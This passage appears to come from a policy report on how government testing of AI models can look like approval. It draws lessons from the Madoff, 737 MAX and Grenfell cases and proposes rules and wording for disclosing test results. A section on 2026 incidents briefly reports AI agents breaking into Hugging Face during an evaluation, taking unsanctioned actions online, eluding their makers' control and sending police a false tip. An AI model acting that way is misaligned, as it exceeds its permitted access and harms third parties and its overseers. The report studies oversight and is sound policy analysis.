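Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones and reporting profits that did not exist. He confessed in December 2008. Prosecutors put the losses at at least $13 billion and possibly as much as $65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*.

The SEC's inspector general then investigated his own agency. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), he told the Senate that his staff had searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. They found that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. One complainant wrote three times between 2000 and 2005, and the last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. Another claimed that Madoff kept two sets of records.

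In response to these complaints, the SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations. In 1992 it suspected that an associate of Madoff's, who had placed all his customers' investments through Madoff, was running a Ponzi scheme. The SEC made sure the customers got their money back, but it did not consider that Madoff might have taken that money from other clients. Its examiners wanted Depository Trust Company records, which could have shown whether any trading took place, but they got them from Madoff instead of the company. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that a direct request to the company would have exposed the fraud that year.

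In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one team about the other. Both teams concentrated on front-running, trading ahead of a customer's order to profit from it. One team drafted a request to an industry body for independent trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, a manager asked a financial institution about trades Madoff claimed to have cleared there and learned that the account had shown no activity in that period. He did not follow up, and his examiners testified that he never told them.

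The second investigation began in 2006, after the complaint with the 30 warning signs. Staff focused mostly on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his disclosures to investors were adequate. At one point they asked whether he held options on a certain date, were told he held none, and did not follow up. Madoff also gave them an account number at a clearinghouse, which would have shown whether his trades were real. Lincoln Daily News reported that he felt very fortunate when nobody called to check it. The fraud lasted another two and a half years.

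The SEC missed Madoff's fraud even though it was not very hard to detect technically. Outside consultants repeated parts of the examinations for a follow-up review, SEC (2009), and concluded that independent trading data would probably have revealed the fictitious trades. Kotz also found that many private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at Madoff and decided that investing with him was unwise. These firms had seen the same warning signs as the SEC.

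Kotz concluded that the SEC's examinations also encouraged more people to invest with Madoff. He found that unsure investors were reassured because the SEC had examined Madoff and found no fraud. Madoff himself cited the examinations when potential investors hesitated. The SEC had not vouched for him, but he could reassure people without misquoting it. Those who invested because of these poor examinations would have been better off if the SEC had never examined him.

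This is the clearest real case in the evidence of harm from implied endorsement. The SEC could demand records and had received specific allegations, while an institute testing a new AI model usually has neither that power nor such allegations. But the private firms also lacked the SEC's powers, and they still noticed that something was wrong. So while weak legal powers are a good excuse for an institute that fails to stop a release, they are a poor one for overlooking evidence it already had.

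Critics blamed individual officials as well as the SEC for missing Bernard Madoff's fraud. The Washington Times (2009) reported that three of the five senior officials who had drawn severe criticism had left by September 2009, including the enforcement director and the head of the inspections office. Some of them might have left anyway, because a new SEC chairman had taken over in January. Senator Christopher Dodd, who chaired the banking committee, called for better financial regulation and for improvements in "the competence of the regulator". The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper ties to the Madoff family had influenced the examiners' work, which left incompetence as the main charge.

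Khuzami and Walsh (2009), who were then in charge of the SEC's enforcement and inspections, acknowledged the agency's "failure to detect the massive fraud" in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme*. This was the last of the stages that Hood and Jennings had looked for, but Kotz's report of more than 450 pages, published ten days earlier, had made the first two hard to defend.

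Madoff gained nothing from the criticism of the SEC. He pleaded guilty and received a 150-year prison sentence.

Investors used Kotz's findings when they sued the government, but three federal appeals courts rejected their claims in 2013. The first ruling came in January, summarised in Justia's *Dichter-Mad Family Partners, et al v. USA* (2013), followed by the New York court's in April and a third in July. All three courts applied the discretionary function exception because the SEC was free to choose whom to investigate and how thoroughly. Klein writes in *Baer v. U.S.* that the investors in the July case could not identify any mandatory policy or guideline that an SEC employee had broken.

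Kotz was considering recommending such rules. One would require examiners to check a sample of trades or balances with an independent party whenever someone made specific allegations of fraud. If the SEC had had that rule in 2004, the investors would have had a better argument against immunity. Public blame can therefore push an agency to adopt firm rules, but the fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to avoid them.

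### The 737 MAX

The FAA had more power over the Boeing 737 MAX than the SEC had used on Madoff, because airlines could not fly the aircraft until the FAA certified it, which it did in March 2017. The aircraft's new flight-control system, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. False readings set the system off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

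The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed Boeing for failures in designing the plane and the FAA for failures in overseeing Boeing and certifying the plane. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

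JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five main factors in the committee's report: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. "Conflicted representation" refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf. All five factors involve Boeing, but the last two also count against the FAA because it had let Boeing do some of the checking.

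Some people blamed the pilots and the airlines. The committee pointed out that both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours. The FAA revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor on the Lion Air plane. It cited nearly ten years of inadequate records among its reasons, so this may simply have been proper enforcement, although blame-avoidance theory also predicts that a regulator under pressure will find a smaller culprit.

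Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was defective. An AI institute might get a similar answer if it missed a danger and defended itself by showing that it had followed its own procedures.

Boeing shared the blame with the FAA but was still badly hurt by the crashes. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that they had led to the grounding of its best-selling jet and to billions of dollars in losses.

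### Grenfell Tower

Blame spread more widely after a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017. Builders had added highly flammable cladding to the block during a refurbishment the year before. According to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*, the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers of the cladding and insulation, and fault or incompetence in almost every company involved in the refurbishment.

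The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, also criticised the bodies that had tested and certified the materials. It found that the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, had lacked scientific rigour in its fire tests of external walls, and that the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, had failed to ensure its certificates were accurate and based on test evidence. The report blamed the government for failing to act on what it knew about the danger of such cladding.

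Victims also blamed more than one party. The Independent's *Grenfell Tower inquiry* (2024) quotes Grenfell United, which represents some of the families, condemning the manufacturers Kingspan, Celotex and Arconic. The group accused previous governments of helping companies to "profit and dictate regulation", and wanted the state to ban some of the firms from public contracts. More than seven years after the fire, the families still did not think justice had been done.

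In all three cases the maker or fraudster took a large share of the blame, and the official checkers took some. This is some evidence against the idea that a tester shields a developer from public blame. But each time, investigators found that the maker had hidden something or been dishonest, and people may be less forgiving of a company that lied than of one that published a tester's bad findings. The cases also became famous partly because checks failed. This comparison would miss any disasters in which the public blamed only the regulator or only the manufacturer.

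The SEC, the FAA and the certifiers at Grenfell also had more formal authority than an AI institute. People might blame a weaker body less, or they might not notice the difference, since journalists can report that "the government tested the model" without explaining what the government could have done about it.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Axios reported in September that the Senate had begun investigating OpenAI over the breach, so at least some legislators scrutinized the developer first.

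Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, noted that the White House had completed its testing framework a few weeks after "rogue agents" broke into real companies. President Trump had ordered the framework in June, before the breach at Hugging Face, so the timing does not show that he was responding to it. Calling the agents "rogue", like calling the attacks "unprompted" in the Pinsent Masons headline, presents the software as the culprit. Readers may then think less about the company that built and ran the agents, or about anyone who had tested them.

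UK AISI's own test runs raised a different question of responsibility, because the institute was operating the agents when they took unsanctioned actions online. Any blame would be for running an experiment carelessly, not for reassuring the public about a dangerous model. OpenAI shifted some responsibility back to the institute by remarking that the agents' instructions were unclear.

In September, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, the president asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to the Associated Press. His administration has not said how it will monitor them. By Weaver's account, this arrangement could suit a politician, because a government that has told companies to police themselves can blame them when they fail.

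American critics have mostly faulted CAISI and the government for doing too little. Members of Congress questioned the centre about having stopped publishing, not about a danger it had missed. The Associated Press noted that CAISI kept a low profile even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to test their own models or hire outside evaluators. Developers can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that the government had weakened independent checks by leaving its role unclear.

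These accounts suggest that politicians turned to the developers sooner than to the testers, but there are too few accounts to show that the testers avoided blame. They also tell us little about what would happen if a model caused harm after a government had tested it and a developer had then released it. A company or institute controls the environment while it develops or tests a model, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible. After release, customers and criminals decide how to use the model, and several parties can blame one another.

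The tested version may also differ from the public one. UK AISI had removed some safeguards, so its agents' behaviour does not show that the public versions would do the same. The institute also knew of no resulting harm, whereas Weaver's theory is about how people react to losses. Implied endorsement would arise from a claim that the model had already been tested successfully, and an incident during testing involves no such claim.

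A better test of the prediction would be a case in which a government institute examined a model without raising an alarm, the developer publicised this, and the released version then caused serious harm. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide. This is closer to ordinary use, but the story gives no information on whether a government had tested the model, so it cannot show how people would judge the tester.

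### How fear of blame could change testing

An institute that expects blame may protect itself before anything goes wrong, for example by writing findings so vague that almost no later event could contradict them. A finding such as "the model may pose risks in some settings" gives the developer nothing to fix. The joint report on o1, by contrast, gave the model's success rate on a set of hacking challenges, which anyone with the same tasks and access to the model can check.

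Secrecy offers similar protection, at least for a while. CAISI's silence is consistent with this, but no published evidence shows that fear of blame caused it. Another reason, according to Toh, is that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. An institute cannot count on its records staying private after a disaster. Kotz read the SEC's internal emails and found letters that examiners had drafted but never sent.

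An institute could also test fewer kinds of risk, which is a form of Weaver's "agenda limitation". A narrow scope is reasonable for a body with few staff, and it may help in court. It becomes a problem if the institute drops an important risk because missing a danger there would be embarrassing. A narrow scope also doesn't reliably prevent public blame. The SEC's examiners limited themselves largely to front-running in 2004 and 2005, and Kotz counted this among their failures.

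Fear could instead make a tester too cautious. Suppose the tester puts the chance that a model is seriously dangerous at *p*. It expects an amount of blame *M* if it stays silent about a dangerous model, and *F* if it raises a false alarm about a safe one. A tester that only wanted to minimise blame would give a warning whenever

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger brings 19 times as much blame as a false alarm, the tester will warn about any model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. But if a missed danger does only four times as much damage to society as a false alarm, the tester should warn only when the chance exceeds 20%. It would issue warnings about models between 5% and 20% mainly to protect itself, and developers who received many of them might stop paying attention.

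These ratios are invented, and the real ones could have the opposite effect. If a false alarm could lead a company to withdraw its next model from testing, *F* would rise and the tester might keep quiet about dangers that deserved a warning. An agency with legal power over the companies would have less reason to worry about this.

Some fear of blame is useful. After the Madoff case, Kotz wanted the SEC to record who decided whether to act on each complaint and why. An AI institute could do the same when a transcript contains something odd. This would make it easier to blame a particular person later, but it would also give that person a reason to read the transcript carefully.

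Publishing a bad result can also be the safer choice for a tester. If Astra attacked a real open-source project, UK AISI could point to its earlier warning, and people would be more likely to ask why OpenAI had released the model. A published clean result gives the tester no such protection and looks worse if the model later does harm. A tester that feared blame might therefore publish its warnings and keep its clean results private. Outsiders would then see only the warnings, without knowing how many other models the tester had examined or how often it had found nothing.

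## Rules and wording that keep a test from passing as an approval

Companies were presenting official paperwork as approval long before governments tested AI models. American lawmakers and regulators responded by forbidding companies to claim such approval for securities and medical devices. A limited search found no similar ban for AI tests, so for now developers and testers largely choose the wording themselves.

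### Bans on claiming approval

A company that offers securities to the American public normally has to file a registration statement with the SEC, which does not judge whether the investment is good. Under Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code), an effective registration does not mean the SEC has found the statement accurate or has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to, such security". It is unlawful to tell a prospective buyer otherwise, and anyone who does so wilfully can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to five years. The front of a prospectus, the document that describes the offer to investors, must also state that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. A limited search found no count of prosecutions.

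Congress also made clear that the SEC's silence is not approval. The SEC can issue a stop order against a misleading registration statement, and under section 23 the absence of a stop order is not a finding in the company's favour. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies this principle to any "action or failure to act" by the SEC. A 1939 law on bonds forbids sellers even to "imply in any manner whatsoever" that the SEC's action or inaction means approval. Congress could put similar wording in the American AI Security Act, so that a developer could not present a missed NSA deadline as the agency's consent.

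Banning a direct claim is easier than stopping people from drawing an inference. The 1934 law was already in force when Madoff reassured investors by citing real SEC examinations.

The FDA's rule on medical devices is broader. It covers devices that reach the market through the 510(k) process, like Lora Lohr's pacemaker. Under *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, "any representation that creates an impression of official approval" because of that process is misbranding. A company can therefore break the rule without writing anything false. Misbranding is a federal offence, and the FDA can ask a court to have the goods seized. A section of the same code on drugs, *What restrictions pertain to the use of the NDC?*, similarly warns companies not to use a drug's code number to imply FDA approval.

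Few enforcement cases are known. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law firm article, counted four FDA warning letters since 2017 that cited the 510(k) rule. Many of the violations were obvious, such as websites that called cleared devices "FDA approved". Thirteen letters cited a related rule, which bars firms from implying that registration with the FDA means approval. Twelve of those came during the COVID-19 pandemic and concerned masks and antibody tests. Nearly all the companies had displayed unofficial "certificates of FDA registration" from third parties, often with the FDA's logo and images of the US flag. Some certificates carried a disclaimer that they did not denote approval. The FDA decided that the disclaimers did not correct the impression, because their wording, design and placement made them easy to overlook.

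In another of Goodwin's cases, a company linked to a genuine FDA listing for a device exempt from 510(k) review, but sold the device for a use that required an authorisation the company did not have. An AI developer would mislead customers in much the same way if it linked to a government report on one version of a model while selling a different one.

A label can also mislead by omission. According to FDA's *Labeling Requirements*, officials must consider whether a label leaves out facts that matter given its other claims. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI might have had to mention the simulated attacks in its short overview of Astra.

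Until Congress repealed the restriction in 1997, federal law went further and prohibited companies from mentioning FDA approval in the labelling or advertising even of devices that had it. An equally strict rule for AI would prevent implied endorsement, but if it covered system cards, it would also have stopped OpenAI from publishing UK AISI's bad findings about Astra. It seems better to forbid the misleading impression of endorsement and let developers mention the test.

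### NIST's own rule

CAISI is part of NIST, which already restricts how people can use its test results. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of results or reports*, NIST's results apply only to the item tested, at the time of the test. Nobody may use them to imply that similar items would perform as well, that NIST endorses the manufacturer, or that NIST guarantees how the item will perform later. The rule also forbids using NIST's results in advertising to sell a product, apparently even if the advertisement is accurate. NIST's reason is that buyers could mistake a finding about one instrument for a finding about others of the same type.

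It is unclear whether this rule applies to AI models. NIST wrote it for customers who send in equipment for calibration or testing, and it treats those customers as having agreed to the terms. A developer that gives CAISI access under a negotiated agreement may not be such a customer. If the rule does apply, a developer cannot use a test of an early checkpoint to promote the released model. The section contains no penalty, and it does not cover the NSA's assessments under Executive Order 14409.

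NIST has stronger rules for the private laboratories it accredits. Accreditation means NIST recognises a laboratory as competent, not that it vouches for the products tested there. NIST (2016) requires any test report that mentions the accreditation to state that the client must not use the report to claim certification, approval or endorsement by a US agency. If some results fall outside the accreditation, the laboratory must say so prominently at the beginning of the report. A laboratory that works for a distributor or reseller of a tested product must also include the rules on citing its accreditation in its contract with that company. NIST can demand corrections, suspend the accreditation or take legal action.

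These rules probably work because laboratories want to keep their accreditation. CAISI has much less leverage, because developers can sell their models without it.

CAISI mentioned no limit on how developers may cite results when it announced its agreements in May 2026. A limited search found no such limit in any published American or British AI testing agreement, although an unpublished agreement may contain one. The British government has published its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which concerns economic growth and public services. The government could also publish a citation clause while keeping the technical terms of its testing agreements confidential.

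### How the EU changed the check after PIP

The EU mainly tried to make the checks behind the CE mark as thorough as the mark implied. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), as adopted in 2017, required unannounced audits at least once every five years and surveillance audits at least once a year. On an unannounced visit, auditors must test samples of the devices or samples from the production line, though they may take samples from the market instead.

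For the riskiest devices, the surveillance audits must also include tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that the quantities bought or produced match the number of finished devices. The quantity check would have shown TÜV's auditors that PIP had bought no Nusil gel in 2004. Patients who assume that somebody has looked at the devices actually on sale are now more likely to be right, though the CE mark is still not a guarantee.

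An AI tester could carry out the secret retest suggested earlier by opening an ordinary customer account after launch and repeating some of its tests on the public model. This would show whether the released version behaves like the one the developer supplied. UK AISI already tests some models after release. A secret retest would be less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities, because the public model may refuse the requests or the developer may block the account. The model might also recognise the test, even if the developer did not know about it.

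### Options for AI testers

Better checks take time and money, whereas a tester can change how it describes its existing ones fairly quickly. The main options fail in different ways:

| Option | How it works | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause on citations | The developer promises to use agreed wording when it mentions the test | Negotiation, and perhaps some lost access | It does not bind journalists, resellers or officials |
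| Standard statement of scope | Every test comes with the same short form | A little staff time | Readers skip it as legal boilerplate |
| List of what was not tested | The form marks each risk area as tested or untested | The tester reveals its gaps | Readers think the list is complete |
| Named version with an expiry | The statement lapses on a set date or after certain changes | Retesting | Old claims stay online |
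| Publication by the tester | The tester releases its own account at launch | Staff time and security review | The account comes late or few people read it |
| Publication of adverse results | Bad findings appear on the same terms as good ones | Possible help to attackers, and strained relations | Developers withdraw or bargain for milder wording |

A contract clause is the most direct remedy, but a developer free to refuse a test can also reject the clause. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI. A critic quoted in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, from the technology news site TNW, complained that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". TNW also noted that the institute had just tested Astra and had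 received an earlier Anthropic model in April, so this may have been a single decision rather than a policy. There is no sign that citation terms played a part, but the episode suggests that a tester cannot ask much of developers.

The clause should therefore require little of developers. If the tester had to consent to every mention, it could stop a developer from reporting bad results or criticising the test. Requiring developers to print a short agreed statement next to any mention would avoid that problem, and a company with nothing to hide would have little reason to object.

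The joint report on o1 could serve as a starting point for the statement. Besides giving the caveats described earlier, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had spent much less on each task than a person would be paid to do it, so the results might understate what o1 could do. But these caveats are spread over several paragraphs of a technical report, and a developer is unlikely to copy them into a launch announcement. A form with a few fixed fields is easier to reproduce, and readers may find it harder to dismiss than a stock disclaimer because its entries change with each test.

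The list of tested and untested areas should cover the same areas for every model. If staff wrote a new list each time, they could leave out an area they should have tested but didn't. A fixed list might read "cyber: tested; chemical and biological: not tested; advice to users: not tested". It should end with "other risks: not tested", which is true of every model and warns readers that the list is incomplete. However, hostile groups could also learn from the list which areas the government has not tested.

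A product name is not enough to identify the version tested, because a developer may change the model and keep the name. The tester could record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. A matching hash would show that the underlying model is the same, but it would not cover filters that run outside the model or tools the developer connects later.

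The expiry of a government's statement about a test should depend on both dates and events. UK AISI's April results for Mythos Preview were out of date by May, when the institute reported on a newer checkpoint, so a one-year expiry would have come far too late. Expiry based only on changes to the model would miss new attack methods invented by outsiders. Renewal is also risky because "the government has renewed its statement" could sound even more like approval than the original.

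A tester that cannot publish its results could still keep a public register of the tests it has started, listing the model, the date and the areas covered. Medical researchers use registers to show which trial results are missing. Journalists could check a developer's claim against the register, and outsiders could see how many tests have no published results. For an institute with a small budget, a register and a one-page form probably offer the most protection for the money, because neither requires further tests.

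The form would also suit private audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. If a company said only "independently audited under the White House accord", a customer would learn as little as from "tested by the government".

### What can stay secret

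Testers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. If an institute announces that one model is unusually good at planning a biological attack, it tells attackers which model to use. Publishing the test tasks would let developers train on them. UK AISI also notes that detailed work on how AI could cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might misuse AI.

These reasons apply mainly to methods and detailed results, and much less to who ran the test, which version they examined and who decided to release the model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, compares AI review with export controls. For decades the government published the technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, above which companies needed to consider the rules, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes that officials similarly publish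 which capabilities trigger a review and keep the tests secret.

Outside checking can also be done in secret. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers, assess the standards, while government agencies still make the final decision. This would take some time and resources and could make the secret results more reliable, but the public would still have to take them on trust.

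A tester can also reveal a result by the way it withholds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it examines 100 models for biological risks and gets 10 alarming results. If it withholds only those 10, readers can infer that any withheld result was alarming. If it also withholds 30 of the other 90, a withheld result has a 25% chance of being alarming (10 out of 40). If it withholds all 100, the chance is 10%, the same as for any model tested, so readers learn nothing from the withholding. The safest approach is to announce before testing that all results in a certain category will stay secret. Such an announcement would have spared readers of the o1 summary from guessing about the missing biology findings.

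The American framework falls short of even the modest openness De Mooy describes. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that it was unclear which models it covered. Semafor reported that organisations on both the left and the right had asked the administration to release the framework.

### Rewriting "tested by the government before release"

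Suppose an invented company, Northfield, announces that its new model, Larch 2, was "tested by the government before release". UK AISI received the 3 March version and tested its hacking skills for three weeks. The model solved 18 of 40 tasks, while the best model then on sale solved 14. Larch 2 did not complete a simulated attack on a company network in any of ten attempts. Northfield then changed the model and released it on 14 April.

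Northfield's claim is true, but a customer could easily misread it. "The government" could mean a regulator with the power to block a product. "Tested" suggests a general check and gives no result. "Before release" is accurate about the timing, but may lead the customer to think the release depended on the result.

Larch 2 solved 45% of the tasks and its closest rival on sale solved 35%. That lead could easily be chance, so it is not enough to say that Larch 2 was better at hacking than any model on sale. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which measures how much a score would vary with a different selection of similar tasks. By their method, each of these scores has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 11 points, which is more than the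 10-point difference.

An accurate version might read:

> The UK AI Security Institute tested the 3 March version of Larch 2 only for hacking ability. The model solved 18 of 40 tasks, and the best model then on sale solved 14, a difference that may be due to chance. Larch 2 did not complete a simulated attack on a company network in ten attempts. Northfield has since changed the model, and the institute has not tested the released version. Northfield decided to release Larch 2, and the institute had no power to stop it.

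This would fit in a system card but not in an advertisement, where Northfield could use a shorter version:

> The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Larch 2 and found it about as good at hacking as the best model then on sale. It tested nothing else. Northfield alone decided to release the model.

Northfield's marketing staff might well prefer to stop mentioning the test. Customers would then lose some information about the model, but they would no longer get the false impression that the government had approved it. The full statement could remain in the system card for anyone who wanted it.

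If the NSA had assessed the model under the classified American process, Northfield could still name the agency, the version and the type of risk, but it would have to replace the scores with a sentence such as "The findings are secret, and this statement does not indicate whether they were good or bad."

The sentence about who decided on the release might also have to change. The American framework is voluntary, but De Mooy describes informal government pressure on developers while officials were preparing it. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. If officials had asked Northfield to delay Larch 2 or restrict who could use it, "Northfield alone decided" would be misleading, and the statement should explain what the government asked and whether Northfield was free to refuse.
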